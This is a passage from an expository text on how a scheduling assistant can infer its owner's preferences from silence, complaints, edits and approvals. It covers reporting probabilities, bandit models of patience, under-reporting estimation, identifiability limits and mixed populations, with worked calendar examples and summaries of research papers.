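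Using an average reporting probability can also mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner never checks same-day moves, and an 80% chance that the owner would report half of the unwelcome ones. The average is 0.4, and putting this into the formula gives a 0.3% chance, after ten silences, that the owner dislikes same-day moves. Treating the two possibilities separately gives the correct figure, 7.9%. More silence will hardly lower it, because an owner who never checks would never complain. If the assistant sent a short note after each move ("Budget meeting now at 14:00"), the owner's silence would be more informative.

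### Habits of praise and blame

So far, a satisfied owner has always been silent. But some people say thank you, and if someone who usually does so stays silent, that is a bad sign. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model that covers both habits. A trainer watches a program act and can give a reward, a punishment or no response. The trainer misjudges the action with probability $\varepsilon$. If the trainer thinks the action is correct, they stay silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise reward it. If they think it is wrong, they stay silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punish it. The chance of silence is then

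$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

If a trainer rewards 90% of the actions they think are correct, punishes 10% of those they think are wrong, and misjudges one action in ten, silence follows 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones. For an action that had an even chance of being correct beforehand, silence lowers that chance to 18%. If the trainer's reward and punishment rates are swapped, silence raises it to 82%. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after correct and wrong actions, silence carries no information. *Policy Shaping*, the method for learning from "right" and "wrong" labels, in effect assumes that every trainer behaves this way.

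Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats that approached from the edges of the screen. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the volunteers usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in six they mostly punished, and in three they rarely responded at all. The volunteers came from a university and two online dog-training communities, one of them devoted to rewards. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who trained a learner drawn as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, usually responded to both correct and wrong moves in 86% of 519 sessions, and usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones in 11%. An assistant therefore can't assume that silence means the same thing from different groups of users.

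It can try to learn the habit instead. If explicit feedback has already established the right action in some situations, the program can check whether silence there tended to follow right actions or wrong ones. Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, does this for all situations at once. For each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,(\text{rewards} - \text{punishments}) + \beta\,(\text{silences})$$

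where $\alpha$ is positive, and $\beta$ is positive or negative depending on whether silence seems to go with correct or wrong actions. For the trainer who mostly rewards in the example above, a silence would count against an action about 70% as much as a punishment. In their user studies, the algorithms needed less feedback than ones that treat rewards and punishments as numbers to add up. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, an earlier paper, likewise reports that interpreting silence correctly can significantly speed up learning. But a wrong assumption is costly: a program that expects punishment for mistakes will take the silence of a trainer who only gives rewards as approval of its worst moves.

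The volunteers' only task was to train the dog, but a calendar's owner is busy with other things and may approve or complain so rarely that there is no feedback habit to learn.

### Silence and patience

An owner may also put up with several unwelcome moves in silence and then stop using the assistant. Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh (2021), in *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience*, analysed this as a *bandit problem*, in which a program repeatedly chooses between actions and learns their value only by trying them.

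In this model, each user has a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and the platform chooses how far to go, for example how many notifications to send. It earns more by going further, but only up to the user's threshold. Each time it exceeds the threshold, the user loses one unit of patience, and leaves for good when none is left. The platform never sees how much patience remains. With *soft feedback*, the user reacts to a welcome action with probability $p_1$ and to an unwelcome one with probability $p_2$.

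The platform keeps an interval in which the threshold must lie. If a user reacts well to 0.3 and badly to 0.6, the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.6. If $p_2 = 1$, the user always objects when the platform goes too far, so silence means that the action was welcome. If $p_1 = 1$, the user always responds to welcome actions, so silence means that the action was unwelcome. If both probabilities are below 1, the platform leaves the interval unchanged after silence, though the user may just have lost a unit of patience. Leaving the interval unchanged ignores some evidence, because silence can still be more likely after one kind of action than the other. With $p_1 = 0.1$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, it is nearly twice as likely after a welcome action as after an unwelcome one.

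Rangi and colleagues measured how much reward their algorithms lose compared with a near-optimal policy that knows how thresholds vary across users, how often users react and how much patience each has left. The total loss grows roughly as $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the number of users, and they proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The loss per user shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, so a platform with a thousand times as many users loses about a tenth as much on each. How long a user waits for a personalised experience depends on initial patience, not on $N$. These results require many users whose thresholds come from one distribution. An assistant with a single owner can't learn from mistakes made with other people, and it may find out that the owner's patience has run out only when the owner switches it off.

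### How often do people complain?

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese chat assistant. The users had agreed to share their logs.

| Signal | How they detected it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | Wording very similar to the previous request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | Wording very similar to the previous request | 4,773 |
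| Skimming | Next message within 30 seconds, and fast for the length of the reply | 756 |
| Complaining | Fixed text patterns | 199 |
| Dismissing the reply | Fixed text patterns | 187 |
| Pressing "dislike" | The button itself | 65 |

A language model then checked the cases that the rules had matched. The counts are of events, and one session can contain several.

Repeated requests outnumber complaints by about 52 to one, but they are weaker evidence. Someone may repeat a request because the answer was bad, the connection failed or they want another version of a story. Hong and colleagues describe behavioural signals as ambiguous, since a user may share a reply because they like it or because they want to complain about it. The fixed text patterns, by contrast, miss any complaint in unexpected words.

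The table therefore doesn't give the reporting probability. If every repeat and rephrasing came from a dissatisfied user, complaints and dislikes would account for about 2% of the visible signs of dissatisfaction. If only one repeat or rephrasing in ten did, they would account for about 15%. Both figures leave out dissatisfied users who did nothing visible, so the true reporting probability would be lower still. Assuming a probability of 0.5 for an assistant like this one would be hard to justify.

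Since users say so little, an assistant might try to predict from its own reply whether the user will be dissatisfied. Hong and colleagues tested 26 language models on 1,000 replies that received positive feedback and 1,000 that received negative feedback. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good replies but only 61.5% of the bad ones. All 26 models tended to predict satisfaction, and one recognised under 12% of the bad replies. The researchers also trained a model on about 17,000 examples of real feedback, and it recognised 72.4% of the bad replies. Three customer-service professionals found the task hard too. Each judged 50 cases and got between 66% and 74% right.

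Whether a reply is too long depends partly on who is reading it. When Hong and colleagues told five models to infer the user's likely knowledge, goal and mood before judging the reply, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average. Asking for more reasoning or giving examples helped less consistently.

In a random sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. Without the matching figure for good replies, we can't tell how many of these users left because of the reply, but we would expect this pattern if they had run out of patience.

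### Estimating what goes unreported

City governments have the same problem with reports of fallen trees. If one neighbourhood reports fewer, it may have fewer fallen trees or more residents who don't call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used duplicate reports to separate these explanations in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*.

Suppose a tree falls at an unknown time, and residents then report it at an average rate of $\lambda$ reports per day until the city deals with it. The average wait for the first report is $1/\lambda$ days, but nobody can measure it directly because nobody recorded when the tree fell. However, the first report proves that the problem exists. From then on, the city knows that there is something to report and can count how many further reports arrive. The estimate is

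$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{reports after the first}}{\text{days of observation after the first report}}$$

If the city follows ten trees for 20 days each after the first report and receives eight more reports, the rate is 8/200, or 0.04 reports per tree per day, and the average wait for a first report is 25 days. If such trees typically lie there for 30 days, the chance that nobody reports one is $e^{-0.04 \times 30}$, or about 30%. About 70% of the trees are then reported, so the city can estimate the true number by dividing the number it knows about by 0.7.

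The city has to choose carefully when to start and stop counting duplicate reports. If it stopped just before each second report, it would always count zero duplicates. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg proved that the method remains valid as long as the start and end of the observation period depend on the reporting rate only through the reports that have already arrived. The count can therefore end when an inspector visits, even if duplicate reports prompted the visit. They also proved that without duplicates, the data isn't enough to separate how often incidents happen from how often people report them.

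They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York between 2017 and 2020. The estimated average wait for a report of a hazard was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers and pavements, which are harder to see, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Counting incidents alone would have been misleading, because areas with higher reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer reported incidents per tree. The researchers also checked their estimates against storms, when the time of the damage is roughly known. However, the average waits do not account for about two-thirds of incidents, which the model puts in a separate group that receives no further reports during the period.

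The main obstacle to using the method for a personal assistant is that it needs several people to report the same problem independently. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg note that it doesn't easily extend to private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. A calendar has one owner, and a second complaint from the same person about the same meeting mostly shows that the first one had no effect. The method suits faults that affect many users at once, such as an update that puts meetings in the wrong time zone, and the researchers mention software bug reports as a possible application. But such reports would reveal little about one owner's preferences, because nobody wants meetings in the wrong time zone, whereas owners disagree about whether a 14:00 budget meeting is a problem.

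For a single owner, the assistant can ask about a random sample of the actions that drew no complaint. Suppose the owner complained about two moves out of 100, and the assistant asks about 20 of the other 98. If the owner says four of the 20 were unwelcome, then about 20 of the 98 probably were, and the owner complained about roughly two of 22 unwelcome moves, or 9%. With only 20 answers, the reporting probability could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The estimate also assumes that the owner answers truthfully about old moves, but the owner may say "fine" just to end the conversation.

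### Which action was to blame?

An *indirect complaint* doesn't name the action that caused it. Suppose that over one day the assistant shortens the owner's lunch break, declines an invitation and moves the budget meeting. In the evening, the owner writes, "What have you done to my calendar?" Beforehand, the assistant thought that the first two actions each had a 10% chance of being unwelcome and the third a 40% chance, independently of each other. If the owner was certain to complain about any unwelcome action, the chance of a complaint was

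$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.514$$

A complaint is certain if a given action was unwelcome, so that action's posterior probability is its prior divided by 0.514, the probability of a complaint. The probabilities for the first two actions rise from 0.1 to 0.19, and the probability for the budget meeting rises from 0.4 to 0.78. They add up to more than one because the owner may have disliked more than one action. An assistant that blamed only the budget meeting, the most likely cause, would be wrong 22% of the time, and even when it was right, it could miss a second problem.

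Suppose the owner's preferences are fixed, and the next day the assistant again shortens lunch and declines an invitation but doesn't move any meetings. If the owner doesn't complain, those two actions must be welcome, so moving the budget meeting caused the original complaint. If the owner complains again, at least one of the two is unwelcome, which is enough to explain the original complaint too. The probability that moving the budget meeting was unwelcome then falls back from 0.78 to 0.40, and the probabilities for the other two actions rise to 0.53 each. The assistant therefore learns more by varying the combination of actions than by repeating the same three every day.

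Complaints may also arrive late. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) analyses the case where rewards arrive after a random delay, the program sees only their total at each moment, and nothing shows which action earned which part. The paper proves that this adds essentially nothing to the program's loss in the long run, provided the program knows the average delay or an upper limit on it. With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, the main term in the loss is $\sqrt{KT}$, the same as with immediate feedback on each action. This is possible because the program can repeat one action for a long stretch. If the assistant moves only budget meetings for a month, most of that month's complaints about its actions must be about budget meetings.

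But the result offers limited encouragement about complaints, because it describes what happens over many rounds and an owner may leave long before then. It also concerns feedback that arrives late, while many complaints never arrive. The missing complaints don't change which kind of unwelcome action has the highest complaint rate if the owner reports every kind equally often. But if the owner notices moved meetings and not declined invitations, the assistant will learn to decline invitations, however well it handles delays.

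When a complaint contains some detail, a language model can try to trace it to a particular step in the agent's work. In *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), a model first states the difference between what the user expected and what they got. It then reads the record of the agent's work backwards from the final reply, looking for the earliest step that doesn't fit the user's expectation, because later steps often just pass an error along. For example, an outdated knowledge-base entry might lead to a wrong database query and then a wrong answer.

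On 60 synthetic records of 2 to 16 steps, in which researchers had planted a fault, the method found the faulty step 72.7% of the time. A second model checks the suspected source before recommending a repair. The test covers factual and procedural errors, which have a definite source to find. But if an owner dislikes the overall effect of three changes that are each acceptable, no single step is at fault.

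### Complaints that explain what was wrong

Many complaints contain more information than "this was unwelcome". Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, use a language model to sort shoppers' follow-up messages into five types. The calendar equivalents might be:

| Type of feedback | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Explicit criticism: the agent broke a stated requirement | "I told you not to touch Wednesdays." |
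| Implicit deduction: the user adds a constraint that the agent could have worked out | "I'm on a plane at two." |
| Pure negative feedback | "No, not that." |
| Comparative preference | "16:00 would be better." |
| Topic shift or abandonment | "Is it going to rain tomorrow?" |

Complaints about a proposed meeting time provide different kinds of evidence. "No, not that" amounts to refusing the proposal, and "16:00 would be better" to choosing between two slots. "I'm on a plane at two" may reveal nothing lasting about the owner's tastes, so an assistant would be wrong to infer a dislike of afternoon meetings from it.

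Zhang and colleagues use the first four types for training and discard the fifth, abandonment, because it provides little information about the quality of the recommendation. Park, Li and colleagues (2020) treat abandonment as a sign of dissatisfaction in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, a study of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They list it alongside interrupting the assistant, cancelling a request and starting the next one with "no" or "I said". Both positions are reasonable, since a shopper may leave because the agent failed or for an unrelated reason. But if these cases are discarded, the agent learns nothing from users who gave up without explaining.

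Zhang and colleagues use hindsight to train a shopping model on complaints. One version of the model writes a reply using only the information available at the time. A second version also receives the user's next message and an explanation of what was wrong, and evaluates the reply word by word. Training moves the first version towards these evaluations, so that it learns to give the reply that would have avoided the complaint.

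Park and colleagues used hindsight in a simpler way. If a user rephrases a failed request and the second attempt succeeds, the second request probably expresses what the user meant by the first. The pairs then become training data without anyone having to label them. In a comparison of 2,000 requests, the updated system interpreted 367 better than the old one and 196 worse, with most of the rest tied. The method counts the second attempt as a success if the user shows no sign of dissatisfaction, so a user who silently gives up at that point could teach the system a wrong meaning.

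Often, though, a complaint identifies the problem without saying what the user wants instead. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 follow-up messages from people working with coding agents and kept the 331 that corrected or clarified something. Of these, 178 pointed out a problem, and 135 of the 178 did not say what the result should be. A language model helped classify the messages, and the researchers reviewed the ambiguous ones.

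Their LiveAsset system infers what a complaint leaves out by comparing the agent's work before and after the complaint. Suppose the owner writes "Why is the budget meeting at two?", the agent moves it from 14:00 to 11:00, and the owner seems content. The change suggests a preference for mornings, which the complaint never mentioned. LiveAsset stores the inferred requirement and checks later work against it. It also stores an explanation of when and why the requirement applies, so that the agent doesn't apply a lesson about budget meetings to a dentist's appointment.

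In tests with simulated users, the agent met 2 to 9 percentage points fewer of the requirements when it was given only the user's messages without the surrounding work, depending on the test and the model. So the context helps to interpret complaints, but remembering the complaints matters more. On one set of research and reporting tasks, an agent with no record of earlier corrections met 22% of the requirements. Giving the agent the complete earlier conversation raised this to 80%, and LiveAsset raised it to 93%. These tests repeated the original tasks. On one benchmark of changed tasks, the complete conversation did better than LiveAsset with one of the two models (96% against 87%) and slightly worse with the other.

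An edit reveals more than most complaints because it shows both that something was wrong and what the user wanted instead. In 2024, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues proposed PRELUDE, a framework for learning from users' changes to an assistant's drafts so that they have less editing to do. A language model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as a liking for short sentences. When a similar task comes up, the assistant retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and follows them. Gao and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails, with a language model playing the user.

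The complaint chain applies to edits too. An owner who moves the budget meeting from 14:00 to 11:00 shows that they prefer 11:00 by enough to justify the trouble of moving it. But they might leave it at 14:00 even if they would prefer another slot, because the change isn't worth the trouble. Leaving the meeting alone is therefore fairly good evidence that 14:00 suits them if moving it takes one drag of the mouse, and much weaker evidence if twelve colleagues have already accepted 14:00.

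## What stays unknown however many signals arrive?

With more answers, an assistant can better estimate how often its owner approves a kind of proposal. Other uncertainties remain no matter how much data it collects. For example, a low complaint rate could mean that the work is good or that the owner is unhappy but hasn't said so.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its answers contains enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Identifiability is a property of the data, so a better learning algorithm can't make up for a lack of it.

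In the Bernoulli approval model, unlimited answers would reveal only the probability of a yes for each kind of proposal the assistant makes. If two sets of preferences give the same probabilities, no number of answers can distinguish them.

### Strong preferences and careless answers

The probability that an owner approves a proposal depends on $(u-b)/s$, the margin by which the proposal clears the owner's line divided by the noise in the owner's answers. Suppose moving the budget meeting to 14:00 clears one owner's line by 0.2, and this owner answers carefully, with $s = 0.25$. A second owner has a margin of 3.2, in the same units, but answers carelessly, with $s = 4$. Both ratios are 0.8, so both owners approve 69% of the time, even though the move matters sixteen times as much to the second. If all their other margins differ in the same proportion, each proposal will get the same approval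 rate from both owners.

Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices identify only the product of the reward's scale and the inverse of the noise. Any claim about how noisy someone's choices are is therefore meaningless until somebody fixes the scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like a highly irrational one with a lot at stake. An analyst who assumes the wrong noise level will also get the size of the rewards wrong.

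One way to fix the scale is to require the weights to be positive and add up to one, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does for comparisons between options. The calendar owner's weights were 0.9 per free hour, −0.2 per colleague disturbed and −0.6 for short notice. If the last two features instead count colleagues left alone and a full day's notice, the weights become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing these by their sum, 1.7, gives weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, and a noise of $1/1.7$, or 0.59.

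This makes both quantities identifiable, but only by assuming that every owner has the same total concern to spread over the features, so it can't show which of two owners cares more. The answers do reveal the ratio between one owner's weights. This owner values a free hour one and a half times as much as a full day's notice, whatever the noise level.

The assistant cannot learn even the ratios between the weights unless its proposals vary. If every freed hour disturbed exactly one colleague, the assistant could learn only the combined value of the hour and the disturbance, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and weights of 1.1 and −0.4 would fit just as well. *The Missing Coefficients* states formally that the differences between the options offered must span every dimension of the preference.

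A common unit would help the assistant compare owners' preferences, but the assistant would still have to assume how much that unit is worth to each owner. For example, it could find out how many minutes of extra work each owner would accept in exchange for a free morning, though a minute is worth more to some people than to others.

### The same approval rate for different reasons

Suppose an owner approves 70% of same-day moves. The owner may slightly favor every such move but answer inconsistently, so that each has a 70% chance of approval. Or the owner may always approve in 70% of situations and never in the rest, perhaps because of school runs that the calendar doesn't show. This is McFadden's ambiguity between one wavering person and a population with mixed preferences, but within a single person.

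The difference matters to the assistant because only the second case has a hidden reason to find. In the first case, every move is mildly welcome. In the second, 30% of moves are unwelcome, and the assistant could avoid them if it knew about the school runs.

If the assistant could see what distinguishes the situations, it could include that as a feature and watch approvals fall on school-run days. If it can't, and it asks only once in each situation, both owners produce the same stream of answers. Asking twice in the same situation separates them. The coin-flipping owner gives the same answer both times with probability

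$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

and the owner with hidden reasons always gives the same answer twice. Six repeated questions are usually enough to tell these two extremes apart, because a coin-flipper would agree with themselves all six times with a probability of only $0.58^6$, or about 4%.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this for a question put to many people, and the same mathematics applies to situations. One answer per person identifies the average but not how much of the disagreement is persistent. A second answer from each person identifies that too, because the persistent part is the covariance between the first and second answers. For the calendar owner, answers from two different situations would agree 58% of the time under either explanation. If answers from the same situation agreed 82% of the time, that would be 24 points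 higher, out of a possible 42, so 57% of the variation would come from the situation and the rest from noise.

An owner who is asked the same question twice may remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make an owner who chose at random look like one with firm reasons. If the assistant waits until the owner has forgotten the first answer, the situation may have changed.

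A third explanation, which repetition can't reveal, is that the owner may often have no view and click yes or no at random because the dialog box offers nothing else. If the owner firmly approves in 40% of situations and is indifferent in the other 60%, the approval rate would also be 70%, since half of the random clicks are yeses. Saravanan and colleagues show that adding an option to abstain, such as "I don't mind", makes it possible to determine how often the owner is indifferent.

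They tested the distinction on synthetic data with three kinds of question, each needing a different response: average out the noise, personalise, or ask for more information. All three kinds had the same distribution of average answers. With 512 single answers per question, a rule for choosing the response did little better than chance. Adding repeats identified the questions that needed personalising, and adding abstentions identified those that needed more information, but only the two together reliably identified all three kinds. The researchers generated the data from their own model, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how real people answer.

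### Preferences and irrationality

All of these explanations assume that the owner tends to approve what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, bias and error. The observer can't see either one, only the resulting behaviour, or policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They consider the best case for the observer, in which it already knows the policy perfectly and can predict everything the person will do.

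Even then, any reward function at all fits the behaviour. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$ regardless. Suppose a calendar owner approves every move that frees a morning. Here are three explanations:

| What the owner wants | How the owner acts on it |
|---|---|
| Free mornings | Always chooses what they want |
| Full mornings | Always chooses the opposite of what they want |
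| Nothing in particular | Clicks yes on such moves out of habit |

All three predict every click correctly, but the assistant should clear the mornings in the first case, fill them in the second, and can do either in the third. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an observer does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives the observer at least half the greatest possible loss.

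Most of the paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out the second and third explanations, even if they seem far-fetched. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The habit explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it adds only a short instruction to ignore the reward to that description. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a short instruction, so the explanation that the owner wants full mornings and always acts against that wish is about as simple as the explanation that the owner wants free mornings and acts on it.

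Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include by how much and for whom. They call this a conjecture and support it only informally. The argument about program length also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. But the reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation can't determine what the owner wants.

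*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post discussing the paper, points out that when two theories in most sciences make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one someone uses to predict. But an assistant also uses preferences to decide what to do, such as whether to clear the morning.

The owner can't settle the matter by saying "I like free mornings" either. This framework treats a statement as more behaviour, and an owner who dislikes free mornings but always acts against their own wishes would say the same thing. To learn from the statement, the assistant has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values vary with details as small as the order of the questions.

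### How much do modest assumptions restore?

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

The usual assumption, called noisy rationality, is that people make mistakes but choose better options more often. It rules out the contrary owner and lets us infer much more about preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible given various kinds of data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a given noise level, the behaviour of a noisily rational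 agent determines its reward function except for two kinds of change, neither of which could turn a liking for free mornings into a dislike. The first adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. The second moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value.

But the assumption has to be roughly true, and people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose the assistant lists three free slots in order of time, and the owner picks the first one 80% of the time because it is at the top. A model that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the owner likes early meetings, and each week's data will make it more confident. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality can't account for all the ways people fall short of being rational, and that inferring their preferences accurately requires richer models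 of how they reason.

In this example, the assistant could discover the problem by shuffling the list. If the owner still picks whatever is at the top, the time of day isn't the reason. No experiment could rule out that the owner simply values having the top item, but almost everyone would be willing to assume otherwise. So the reply largely succeeds against extreme cases like the contrary owner. Systematic error that nobody has thought to model is the more serious difficulty, because the standard assumption then leads the assistant to a confident wrong answer with no sign of the mistake.

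### Several people behind one signal

The answers may come from more than one person, although the discussion so far has assumed a single account owner. A director and a secretary may both respond through the same account, and a company that pools answers to build a prior for new users combines those of thousands of people.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when pooled answers can reveal the mix of preferences in a population. Suppose that each person compares two options once, half the people have preference weights $\beta$, and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, $-\beta$. The logistic curve is symmetric, so for every pair the two halves cancel:

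$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-z) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $z$ is the difference in utility for the first half. Every comparison comes out at 50%, whatever $\beta$ is. A company with a million such answers couldn't tell a bitterly divided population from one that doesn't care.

Asking owners to pick the best of three options can reveal a split in preferences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of all owners want meetings as early as possible and the other half want them as late as possible, with each step between 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00 worth 2 units of utility. Given any two of these times, owners overall choose each one half the time. Given all three, early owners pick 9:00 about 87% of the time, late owners pick 15:00 about 87% of the time, and each group picks noon only 12% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, owners would pick noon a third of the time.

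Chidambaram and colleagues take the general proof from earlier work in econometrics. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in known features, that the features vary enough, and that people's tastes don't influence which options they see. These conditions matter, since *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example of two different mixtures that can't be told apart even with three-way comparisons.

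Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave one answer. With two options, the trained models predicted the opposed groups' preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time, close to chance. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the groups already labelled reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third group, accuracy was slightly lower with three options than with two (63.4% against 65.1%). Identifiability guarantees the right answer as the amount of data grows without limit, but these results suggest that getting close can take a lot of data.

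Another option is to collect many varied comparisons from each person. The number needed grows with the number of weights, so this is impractical when a model describes text by thousands of features. It is more practical for a calendar assistant, because a few features may be enough and the same owner can keep answering for months.

When the mix of preferences can't be learned, the average isn't necessarily easier to learn. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the best single policy for a mixed population uses the average reward across types of user, and that finding it requires extra information about who gave which answer. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains why the standard method of fitting one logistic model to everyone's answers goes wrong. Someone who cares strongly about a choice nearly always picks the same side, and the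 fit gives little weight to such predictable answers.

Suppose 70% of owners gain 1 unit of utility from a new scheduling rule and the other 30% lose 5 units. The average change is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.8$, so the rule does more harm than good. But about 73% of the first group and under 1% of the second choose it over the old rule, so it gets 51% of the vote. A single logistic model therefore assigns it a positive utility. Making the minority's loss a hundred times larger would hardly change the result.

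The sign estimator fits utilities to predict which option wins each comparison, ignoring how decisively it wins. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of the average utilities if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but it doesn't recover the size of those utilities. For linear utilities, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times as many answers.

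The symmetry condition is essential. In the scheduling example, tastes are lopsided, and the sign estimator would also choose the harmful rule because that rule wins 51% of comparisons. No method can recover the average from such data for every possible mix of tastes.

Still, the estimator may do well when symmetry holds only approximately. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated people based on real ones, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, where 0° would be perfect and 90° would mean no relation. Disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The remaining angle is still large, so the estimated weights are a poor guide to why people prefer what they do, even though they usually predict the population's preference correctly. According to a later summary of *The Sign Estimator*, it also predicted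 preferences more accurately than the standard method in tests that included real feedback datasets.

### Actions the assistant never proposes

The assistant's choice of questions limits what it can learn. If it never proposes moving a meeting with the owner's boss, it gets no approvals or refusals for such moves and can only extrapolate from other meetings.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use ideas from causal inference to describe when extrapolation works. One condition is *positivity*, which requires every combination of relevant features to have some chance of appearing. Their example is answers that are both complete and concise, which are so rare that it is hard to learn how people value each quality separately. Similarly, if a calendar assistant always clears mornings by moving meetings to the afternoon, it can't learn whether its owner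 likes free mornings or afternoon meetings. To learn which, it would sometimes have to move a morning meeting to another morning or cancel one.

Another condition is that no hidden factor influences both what people see and how they judge it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A model trained on these ratings may predict that people in general like jargon. Similarly, an owner who turns the assistant on only in busy weeks will approve moves they would refuse in a quiet week.

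An assistant that learns from refusals can also prevent itself from discovering some preferences. Suppose it drops any kind of proposal that the owner refuses the first two times. If the owner would approve some kind 70% of the time, the first two answers still have a 9% chance of both being no. The assistant then never proposes it again, so it never receives the approvals that would correct the mistake. Occasionally proposing something at random avoids this, but the owner will find some of those questions pointless.

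### Decisions that need less than the whole preference

An assistant can often choose well without knowing everything about the preference. It can't distinguish the careful owner with a margin of 0.2 from the careless one with a margin of 3.2, but both want the budget meeting moved. To choose between 14:00 and 16:00, the assistant only needs to know which time the owner prefers. To decide whether to move the meeting at all, it only needs to know which side of the line the move falls on.

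The same is sometimes true of the owner who approves 70% of same-day moves. If the owner is a coin-flipper, every move is mildly welcome. If the owner has hidden reasons, 30% of moves are unwelcome, but moving meetings still does more good than harm overall as long as an unwelcome move does less than $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a welcome one does good. Within that limit, an assistant that can't ask again should move the meeting under either explanation.

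Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, turns this into a test for a particular decision by listing every mix of preferences that fits the records and checking whether they all favour the same choice. In the paper's example, two customers' software agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The bookings show that the hotel suits both customers, but not whether the hotel should invest in soundproofing or transport links. If a change would make one type of customer worse off by 0.3 and the other better off by 0.5, and both types leave identical records, the average effect could be anything from −0.3 to 0.5, however many bookings are recorded.

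Gupta also had two language models choose products for synthetic customers. One model picked the best option 73% of the time and the other 56%, yet the records of their choices didn't settle any of the 36 comparisons between possible improvements, partly because the sample was limited and the error bounds were cautious. In a smaller follow-up, recording each customer's most important preference settled three of nine comparisons for each model, while the matching records of choices settled none. The models' instructions already included the customers' preferences, so the test shows the value of keeping such information, not how easily an assistant could infer it.

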